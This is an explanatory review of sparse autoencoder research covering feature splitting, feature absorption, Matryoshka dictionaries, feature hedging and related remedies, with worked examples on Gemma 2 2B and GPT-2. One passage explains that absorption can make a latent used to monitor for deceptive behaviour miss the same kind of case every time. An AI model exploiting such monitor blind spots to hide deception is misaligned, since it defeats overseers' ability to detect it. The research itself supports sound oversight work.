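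A wider dictionary has room for feature 3, but also for more combinations. Suppose that "the", mathematical prose and topology are three features at right angles. When all three are present, three separate latents have a total activation of 3, a latent for "the" in mathematics plus one for topology has 2.41, and a single latent for all three has 1.73. Till suggests that a small dictionary learns "the" in mathematics because this combination is common, and that a larger one also learns "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra.

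Bricken and colleagues conjectured the opposite, that wider dictionaries come closer to the model's features. Till thinks the model's features are things like "the" and "mathematical prose", and that widening the dictionary moves it further from them. Both accounts predict clusters of similar latents that become more specific with width, so we can't use splitting to decide between them.

Till proposed two tests. The first checks whether the direction of a latent such as "the" in mathematics is roughly the sum of the directions for its parts. The second adds a term to the training loss that penalizes latents for having similar directions. If the model's features are close together, forcing the latents apart should make the reconstruction much worse.

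A reader tried the second test on a one-layer model with a dictionary of 8,192 latents. Adding the penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to 18. This is mildly encouraging for Till, but the experiment was quick and used a single dictionary. The reader did not report whether the latents became easier to interpret or whether rarer features appeared. Bricken and colleagues' argument about "Lagrangian" also remains a reason why the model itself might have some units for a word in a context.

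Till also doubted that any L1 coefficient would avoid the problem, because Anthropic's dictionaries split at every value it tried. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests that tuning could help. It finds that latents mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high, and separate them at the correct L0. For Gemma 2 2B, its estimate of the correct L0 matched the L0 at which a few latents best identified given properties of a text. It also concludes that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0. Tuning may not help with nested features such as dogs and labradors, because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty at any L1 coefficient. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the width or sparsity was not enough to prevent absorption in real models.

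### Splitting where there is nothing to split

The split latents in the examples so far correspond to real combinations of features, but Shi and colleagues describe a case by Makelov and colleagues in which the latents do not. The data are random points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the only feature is which cloud a point came from. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 latents built from random directions had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so the larger dictionary's advantage did not come from memorising a sample.

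The same researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. A binary property of the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that latents split in this way have different roles in the model.

### The condition on an optimal pair

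Dorrell asks what must be true of any dictionary whose loss no small change can reduce. Take two latents, a parent and a child, and make the following change:

1. On every token, reduce the parent's activation by a small fraction of the child's activation.
2. Tilt the child's direction towards the parent's to make up the difference.

This is the gradual step from the dog example. It leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty. It doesn't work if the child fires on a token where the parent does not, because the parent's activation would have to go below zero, which the autoencoder does not allow. Raising all of the parent's activations by a constant would avoid this but increase the penalty on every token.

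An optimal dictionary must contain enough such obstacles to block every change of this kind. For a pair of latents that are both silent on at least some tokens, the requirement is

1 − cos θ ≤ *m* / *a*

where θ is the angle between their directions, *m* is the child's strongest activation on any token where the parent is silent, and *a* is the child's average activation over all tokens, including those where it is zero. The condition must also hold with the roles of the two latents exchanged.

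If a labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does, *m* is zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general dog latent and a separate labrador latent nested inside it, whatever the language model represents.

The absorbing dictionary passes because its labrador latent fires at 1.41 when the dog latent is silent. If labradors appear on one token in 1,000, the labrador latent's average activation is 0.00141, so *m*/*a* is 1,000, while 1 − cos θ is 0.29. A dictionary that divides all dogs into separate breeds also passes, because the breeds exclude each other and each breed's latent fires only when the others are silent.

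### The check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary of 24,576 latents trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. The training text was OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. In a sample of some 65,000 tokens from the same source, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still without a violation. Dorrell also tested a version of the condition for larger groups on sets of up to 100 latents and found no violations.

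To check that the test could fail, Dorrell applied the same dictionary to data it was not trained on. English Wikipedia produced no violations among pairs, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code all produced some. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it fires so often that latents for ordinary grammar fire only when it does. In the English sample, one of those grammar latents fired 2,129 times, 2,115 of them without the foreign-word latent.

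Moving the dictionary to another layer had a similar effect. With the same English text, 22 pairs violated the condition at layer 6 and 146 did at layer 4, but none did at layers 7 and 9.

These results fit the theory, since English text is full of nested categories that a dictionary could have represented with nested latents. But the test is easy to pass. If a child fires at strength 1 on one token in 1,000, its average activation is 0.001, so firing at 0.002 on a single token without the parent is always enough to pass. A latent that is almost perfectly nested in another would therefore pass because of one stray activation. The violations on French text show that the dictionary no longer fits the data well, not that the language model has a hierarchy there.

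The theory's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy all of them and still not be optimal. They apply to an idealised form of dictionary learning, in which each token receives the best possible activation values under an L1 penalty. A real autoencoder has to compute these values with a simple encoder, and many newer designs do not use the L1 penalty. The training objective would thus produce a dictionary without nested latents whether or not GPT-2 represents hierarchies, so their absence is little evidence either way.

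### Does splitting ever stop?

In the idealised theory, splitting continues until each data point has its own latent. If two latents with different directions fire on a token, a new latent pointing along the token's activation vector can give the same reconstruction with a smaller total activation. The saving of √2 over 2 is one case of this. Data points that lie in the same direction from the offset can share a latent, and those within λ/2 of the offset need none. Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion activation vectors, so the limit for their data could be billions of latents, none of which would describe anything general.

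A quantity that varies along a single line is an exception. Dorrell shows that it needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions, however many are available. When he gave the optimisation ten units for such a quantity, it used two.

A real encoder may not reach the limit. In the discussion of his post, Till pointed out that a latent tuned to one activation vector would also fire on others in nearby directions, unless they all had the same length. For example, a latent that fires when the component along its direction exceeds 0.87 will fire on vectors of length 1 within about 30 degrees, on vectors of length 2 within about 64 degrees, and never on vectors of length 0.5.

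In the parity experiment described above, the feature count levelled off when the L1 penalty was strong enough, which suggests that splitting can stop in practice, but a level count can hide a growing number of rare latents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* calculates the count as e^H rather than counting active latents, where H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ is latent i's share of all activation in the dictionary. If 100 latents have equal shares, the count is 100. If another 1,000 latents appear and share 1% of the activation equally, the count rises only to about 108.

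The experiment also seems to conflict with the toy example. The penalty causes splitting in the toy example, but in the experiment the count kept growing when the penalty was weak. According to the paper, a weak penalty lets the autoencoder divide a feature arbitrarily. Dorrell's theory suggests that the region around the offset where no latent fires may also matter, because a stronger penalty enlarges it. The experiment also gave each latent the same encoder and decoder weights, which rules out the encoder in the dog example. It therefore shows that a count can settle in one small setting, but not that dictionaries for language models will settle on the right features.

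### Features that form curves and surfaces

Splitting could also continue because some features form curves or surfaces, a possibility Bricken and colleagues raised. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) call such a feature a feature manifold. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, they studied this possibility using points on a circle.

Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, with a total activation that averages 1.27. An ideal encoder that used only the two latents nearest each point would reduce this average to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced latents and to 1.006 with 24. The minimum is 1, reached when every point has a latent pointing straight at it. Each new latent therefore reduces the total by less. In the experiments, the loss also kept falling as the latents covered the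 circle in shorter pieces, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents.

These small savings matter because the latents could have gone to rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. They assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), so with α = 0.5, the 100th feature occurs 1/1,000 as often as the first. If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for each, so a dictionary of *N* latents learns the *N* most common features.

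For manifolds, they assume that the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to *n*^−β, so when β is small, the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added. The number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width *N* if β is larger than α, but only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only about 29 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

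The calculation assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy spaces at right angles to each other, which absorption and superposition both violate. The manifold's shape also matters. When the researchers let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders did not cover the manifold in small pieces and the loss levelled off early. A likely reason, which Till gave, is that a simple encoder can't isolate a narrow range of directions when vectors differ in length. If features in language models vary in strength like this, manifolds may use up few latents.

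Shi and colleagues review evidence that some dictionaries use many latents for a single manifold. In experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, dictionaries of five designs spread each manifold over far more latents than it has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of these dictionaries used some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits.

It is less certain that the model treats such a curve as a single feature. Engels and colleagues found circles for days of the week and months in several models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of a layer's activations from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. But Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds crowd out rarer features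 in real dictionaries, because nobody knows α or β for a language model.

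## Absorption: the first-letter test and Matryoshka dictionaries

In the dog example, the training loss is lower for a dictionary whose dog latent does not activate on labradors. To find such gaps in real dictionaries, researchers need a property they can check for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the token's first letter, which a program can read directly from the spelling, without a proxy like the one for Arabic script.

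The task also has the nested structure that causes absorption. The token "short" always begins with "S", just as a labrador is always a dog, and a wide dictionary may well have a latent for "short". A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it has to learn the spelling in training. After ten solved examples, Gemma 2 2B, the model used in most of the experiments, named first letters with high accuracy for both short and long tokens, although it got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they became longer.

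### Probes as the reference

The prompts contain a few solved examples and end with a phrase such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with "D". The researchers recorded the residual stream vector at the token for each word, such as "dog", and trained one linear probe per letter on these vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its weights form a direction. They trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and used the other 20% for the comparisons.

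The probes show whether a single direction is enough to read the first letter of a token from the activation vector. If the probe detects the "S" in a token but the "starts with S" latent does not activate, the vector contained the information and the latent failed to capture it.

The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained for every layer of the model. The researchers used dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at a range of sparsities. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. One or two latents were usually clearly more similar to it than the rest, and another selection method gave nearly identical results.

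They then measured each latent's precision (the share of its activations that fall on tokens with the right letter) and its recall, which is another name for sensitivity. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

No dictionary matched the probes' F1 score. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 had the reverse. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also depended on the letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available.

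It isn't surprising that the probes do better, since they were trained on labelled examples of this task. Low recall is still a problem for anyone who relies on the label "starts with S".

### The latent that misses "short"

In one layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words beginning with "S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with "S" but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter.

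Another latent, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other "S" words, so it adds about as much of the "S" direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 normally would.

This could still have been a geometric coincidence, so the researchers tested whether the model uses that component. They ablated one latent at a time and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

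They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. It no longer had a significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter from the latent's "S" component and not from the rest of its direction. This is the same absorption as in the dog example, but in a real model, with "starts with S" in place of the dog and "short" in place of the labrador.

### Telling splitting from absorption

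A latent can also have low recall because of ordinary feature splitting. In a dictionary for layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on those that begin with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this harmless, because both latents are easy to find and each follows a clear rule.

To separate the two cases, they used *k*-sparse probing, which trains a probe on only the *k* most useful latents. If one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For "L", adding a second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For "N", a second latent made no clear difference. A latent for "short" also adds little to the score, because it covers a single word among thousands.

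With the split latents identified, they measured absorption as follows:

1. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter are silent.
2. On up to 200 of these tokens per letter, estimate the ablation effect of every active latent with integrated gradients, a faster approximation of ablation.
3. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
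4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

If the probe recognises 1,000 tokens, the main latents miss 150 of them, and a single other latent fires in their place on 100 of those 150, the absorption rate is 10%. The other 50 misses remain unexplained.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results. They expect the method to undercount absorption because it ignores tokens where several latents share the absorption and tokens where the main latent still fires weakly. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because at around layer 18 attention moves the first-letter information to the end of the prompt. Ablating latents at the original token then has little effect, whether or not they have absorbed anything.

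### Wider and sparser dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, which included hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate rose with the width of the dictionary and fell with its L0. It differed widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in dictionaries they trained themselves for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

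Width matters because a larger dictionary has room for more latents that each respond to one word, and each of these can replace a general latent on that word. Sparsity matters because absorption lets the dictionary represent a word with one fewer active latent. This is also why absorption occurs in TopK dictionaries, even though they have no L1 penalty. Their number of active latents is fixed, so using one instead of two for "short" allows another latent to be active.

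Absorption can occur without a perfect hierarchy. In a toy model, the researchers let the child feature occur without its parent 5% of the time. When both features were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of its usual 1.00. In another toy model, the child never occurred alone, but the parent feature's strength varied. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1.00, and did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. The researchers call this partial absorption. On a dashboard, such cases would appear among the weak activations, which a reader might dismiss as noise.

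### What the gaps mean for monitoring

Suppose someone uses one latent to detect a particular behaviour in a model. If the latent missed 5% of cases at random, and the behaviour showed up on ten tokens of a text, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten trillion. But absorption makes the latent miss the same kind of case every time. If it fails on a particular word, and all ten tokens are that word, it will miss all ten.

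Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about detecting bias and deceptive behaviour. They found a related problem when they tried to make Gemma 2 2B name a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best dictionaries, edits in layers 7 to 9 had a substantial effect on average, but they succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. The edits worked better with narrower dictionaries.

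The first-letter task may exaggerate how often absorption happens. Thousands of tokens begin with "S", and many are common enough to have their own latents, each of which marks a token that the "starts with S" latent might miss. A latent for a behaviour with fewer common special cases might miss fewer examples. Checking this requires labelled examples, which could also be used to train a probe.

A latent's direction may still be usable on inputs where absorption makes its activation unreliable. In the dog example, the dog latent's direction is still exactly **g**, and its dot product with the activation vector is 1 for every dog, including labradors. In a language model, interference from other features would make this dot product noisier.

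### Matryoshka dictionaries

Researchers need a wide dictionary to get specific latents and a low L0 to get readable descriptions of each token, so changing the width or the L0 is not a practical fix for absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss instead. The design, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first *m* latents. In the main experiment, the dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

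The encoder computes the activation values once, and each nested dictionary makes its own reconstruction from the latents it contains:

**x̂**ₘ = **b** + Σᵢ₌₁…ₘ fᵢ **d**ᵢ

The loss adds up the errors of all the reconstructions:

L = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖² + α L_aux

Here *m* runs over the five sizes, and L_aux is the extra term that keeps latents from dying. BatchTopK sets the sparsity, so there is no L1 penalty. An ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder is the special case with one size.

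The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 are used in only one. The first group has to reconstruct every activation vector alone, which works best if its latents are general enough to be useful on many tokens. If its "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", a more specific latent from a later group could correct only the larger reconstructions that include it.

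The dog example shows how this changes the balance. Take an L1 version with two latents and two nested sizes. The first size contains only the dog latent, and the second contains both. On a labrador token, ignoring shrinkage, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| Dog latent on a labrador | Error with the first latent only | Error with both latents | Activations summed over both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
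| Fires | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Silent (absorption) | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

In an ordinary autoencoder, absorption lowered the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ without adding any reconstruction error. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, it lowers the penalty by 1.59λ but adds 1 to the error, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 0.63. With λ = 0.1, the absorbing dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with a tree of nested features. An ordinary autoencoder absorbed the parent features into their children, while the Matryoshka version recovered the tree with only small errors. The dictionary had as many latents as features, which is a favourable setting.

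They then examined a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

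### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main comparison used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 500 million training tokens. At a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka dictionary therefore nearly eliminates absorption on this task, but its reconstruction is slightly worse. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because absorption is one way an ordinary autoencoder meets its sparsity target. At higher L0 values, putting the Matryoshka reconstruction into the model harmed the model's predictions no more than using reconstructions from the other designs. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer.

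Bussmann and colleagues also ran three tests on properties other than spelling:

- Sparse probing asks how well a single latent can answer yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. There were 35 such tasks. Matryoshka dictionaries beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all the other designs at low L0.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which all the nurses are women. The researchers set the latents for gender to zero and checked whether the classifier became better at recognising the profession.
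- Targeted probe perturbation sets the latents for one category to zero and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse.

The Matryoshka dictionaries clearly outperformed all six alternatives on both removal tests. To do well on these tests, a dictionary must represent the whole concept, and little else, in a few latents, which splitting and absorption both make harder. The Matryoshka dictionaries' automated interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's, which fits the earlier evidence that a latent with large gaps can still have a good description of the texts on which it does fire.

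The Matryoshka latents also overlapped less than the BatchTopK ones. The researchers trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions to see how much of each direction was a mixture of shared parts. It explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. On models trained to play board games, where the right features are known from the rules, the Matryoshka design had no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0.

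Choosing the number and weights of the nested sizes involves a compromise. Three sizes gave better reconstructions than five but more absorption. Ten sizes reduced absorption slightly more than five but worsened the reconstructions and interpretability scores. Giving the small dictionaries less weight improved the model's predictions but brought back some absorption.

### The effect of width in SAEBench

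*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight kinds of measurement. Each autoencoder had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. As width increased, absorption got worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also became less effective at removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka autoencoders generally improved.

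Reconstruction and automated interpretability, by contrast, generally improved with width for all designs. Someone who judged the dictionaries by these two measures, or by reading dashboards, would choose the widest one and might not notice that its general latents had become less reliable.

Wider dictionaries did worse on the removal test even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents set to zero. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the test, by zeroing a fixed number of latents, removes a smaller share of a wide dictionary. However, all widths had the same amount of training data, so the widest may have been less fully trained.

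Unlike the original test, the benchmark measures absorption without ablation, by comparing how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute 4 and the others 5, the score for that token is 5/9, or 0.56. This method works at every layer and includes partial absorption. However, the published settings require no minimum similarity to the probe or minimum contribution, so any active latent that points even slightly towards the probe adds to the score. The benchmark may therefore overcount absorption, whereas the original test probably undercounts it. Bussmann and colleagues took their evaluations from SAEBench, so their rate of 0.49 doesn't necessarily mean that the main latents were inactive on half of the tokens.

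In SAEBench, the Matryoshka advantage was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and often disappeared above that range. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the design had no advantage in spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model of this size represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the SAEBench and Matryoshka papers, so SAEBench is not fully independent evidence for the design.

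### Feature hedging

A more basic objection is that a Matryoshka autoencoder contains several small dictionaries, and small dictionaries have a defect of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features together, which they call hedging. The broad dog latent that included some of each breed's direction was an example.

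Hedging is easiest to see with a single latent. Suppose that 30% of tokens are about dogs other than labradors, 10% are about labradors, and the rest contain neither feature. Suppose also that there is no sparsity penalty and that the latent reads and writes along the same direction. If it points exactly along the dog direction, it reconstructs the other dogs perfectly and has an error of 1 on each labrador, for an average of 0.10 over all tokens. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards the labrador direction, the error rises to 0.08 on other dogs but falls to 0.45 on labradors. The average is then 0.07, the lowest possible. The latent that reconstructs best therefore includes a small labrador component in its reconstruction of every dog token.

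An L1 penalty doesn't remove this mixing, because a labrador never appears without a dog, so the tilted latent fires no more often than the pure one. When two features are positively correlated but each can occur alone, the tilted latent fires more often, and a strong enough penalty prevented hedging in the toy experiments. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and the penalty again didn't help.

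Hedging and absorption have different causes and respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on the general latent | Fails to fire on some cases | Direction contains part of another feature |
| Where it appears | Encoder and decoder differ | Encoder and decoder change together |
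| Wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing to train it. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new latent now represents, so the difference between its versions in the two copies should lie along the new latents' directions. They measured this overlap and subtracted the amount that random directions would give.

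The tests covered layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536, and Llama 3.2 1B. Hedging was far stronger at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. L0 had a much smaller effect than width.

The smallest dictionary in the Matryoshka experiment on Gemma had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is strong. Chanin and colleagues conclude that the Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging. They found that adjusting the weight of each nested size can balance the two better, although both problems remain. The good results on the removal tests suggest that the design is often worthwhile, but a general latent that fires wherever it should may still have a direction that mixes in other features.

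Matryoshka training also does not guarantee that a dictionary will learn the same general latents in another training run or at another sparsity, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Other remedies

Korznikov and colleagues proposed OrtSAE in 2025, which adds a penalty for latents with similar directions. In the dog example, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the absorbing dictionary and zero in the obvious one, so a strong enough penalty gives the absorbing dictionary the higher loss. Till had suggested a similar penalty as a test of whether the model's features lie close together. If some of them do, OrtSAE would push their latents apart too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, object that the penalty acts on the decoder, while absorption is a latent failing to fire, which depends on the encoder. In their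 comparison of designs, they credit OrtSAE with countering absorption and preserving reconstruction, but not with solving splitting.

A matching-pursuit autoencoder picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. This avoids some of the errors of a one-step encoder, but it does not remove the reason for absorption. With the absorbing dictionary from the dog example, it picks the labrador latent first. Subtracting that latent's contribution leaves nothing, so the search stops without using the dog latent. The obvious dictionary needs two steps for the same token. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests matching-pursuit and Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, so the test also has the shortage of latents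 that leads to hedging.

C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, looks at a whole batch of tokens at once. For two latents with similar directions, it squares each latent's activations, adds them up over the batch, takes the square root, and penalizes the sum of the two results. Suppose a batch contains 90 dogs that are not labradors and 10 that are:

| Dictionary | Sum of activations (L1) | Batch penalty before weighting |
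|---|---|---|
| Dog latent fires on all dogs | 100 + 10 = 110 | √100 + √10 = 13.2 |
| Dog latent silent on labradors | 90 + 14.1 = 104.1 | √90 + √20 = 14.0 |

The L1 penalty is lower for the absorbing dictionary, while the batch penalty is lower for the other one. Because of the square root, a latent that is already active on many tokens adds little to the batch penalty by firing on a few more. This advantage depends on the parent feature often occurring without the child. If the batch had as many labradors as other dogs, the two dictionaries would have the same batch penalty, and with more labradors than other dogs, the absorbing one would have the lower penalty.

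Applying this penalty to every pair would merge unrelated latents, so C²R compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour and multiplies the penalty by the square of their cosine similarity. In the dog example, this weight is zero for the obvious dictionary and one half for the absorbing one. The weight alone would be enough to favour the obvious dictionary in this example, so C²R is closer to OrtSAE than it appears from the batch calculation.

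Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Their mathematical guarantee holds only under a condition on how common and how strong the two features are. In their dictionaries of 65,536 latents, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met this condition, and most of the rest showed little absorption.

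## Comparing GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes and seeds

Narrow dictionaries suffer from feature hedging and wide ones from feature absorption, so one might hope that an intermediate width yields the right latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the right latents as a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The true features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured would be such a set.

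### Adding latents from a wider dictionary

Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask introduced a test of completeness in a 2024 forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, each twice as wide as the one before. All eight used the same L1 coefficient. Five of them are shown here, with loss recovered measured against replacing the activations with their average:

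| Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

The error is still falling at the largest width. The wider dictionaries might have latents for things the narrower ones miss, or they might describe the same things in more detail. To find out which, Bussmann and Leask took one latent at a time from a wide dictionary and added its contribution, f**d**, to the reconstruction of a narrow one.

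Let **r** be the part of the activation vector that the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct. Adding the latent changes the squared error by f² − 2f(**r** · **d**), so the error falls only if **r** · **d** is more than half of f. Suppose f = 2. If the narrow dictionary missed this component entirely, **r** · **d** is 2 and the error falls by 4. If the narrow dictionary had already reconstructed it, **r** · **d** is 0 and the error rises by 4, because the reconstruction contains the same component twice.

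They did this for all 1,536 latents of the second dictionary, adding each to the dictionary of 768. They also computed each latent's highest cosine similarity to any direction in the narrow dictionary. Latents with unfamiliar directions mostly lowered the error, and latents with familiar ones mostly raised it. The changeover came at a similarity of about 0.7, so they used this value to sort the latents into "novel" and "reconstruction" latents:

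| | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

By this rule, 43% of the latents are novel and 57% are reconstruction latents. The post's summary gives 35% and 65%, but doesn't link those figures to a particular pair of dictionaries.

The rule is a shortcut, and its result differs from the measured effect on the error for 310 latents, or 20%. It can also misclassify combinations. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold. One that combines three equally has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even if the narrow dictionary had a latent for every part. Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold splits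 a continuous distribution of similarities.

The changes in error are better evidence that the narrow dictionary is incomplete. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and the closest latent in the narrow dictionary, which fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", has a similarity to it of only 0.35. Where the "make sure" latent is active, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, and the wider one's is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. The full dictionary of 1,536 latents has an error 18% lower than the narrow one, so the novel latents alone account for about half of the improvement, although adding them also raises L0.

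### Swapping groups of latents

Also adding the reconstruction latents would duplicate what the narrow dictionary already has, so the matching narrow latents must be removed. Bussmann and Leask linked every pair of latents from the two dictionaries with a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a whole. For example, if narrow latent A resembles wide latents 1 and 2, and narrow latent B resembles 2 and 3, then both A and B must be removed when 1, 2 and 3 are added, because B would otherwise overlap with 2.

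Some groups are simple, such as the pair of latents for the word "with", one from each dictionary, whose directions have a similarity of 0.99. Other groups show ordinary feature splitting. For example, a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary splits into latents for single days in the 49,152-latent dictionary, and the weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions.

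Groups like the one with A and B are harder to explain as splitting, because latent 2 resembles two narrow latents. Leask and colleagues suggest that such latents combine features, as a latent for blue squares would combine "blue" and "square". Such combinations would follow from Till's argument about the sparsity penalty.

Adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups turns one dictionary into the next larger one. Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 this way, passing through each width in between. The additions raised L0 and the swaps lowered it, since the wider dictionary represents the same material with fewer active latents. Most single swaps increased the error slightly, but both stages improved the reconstruction on average. The transition was smooth, and no width stood out as complete.

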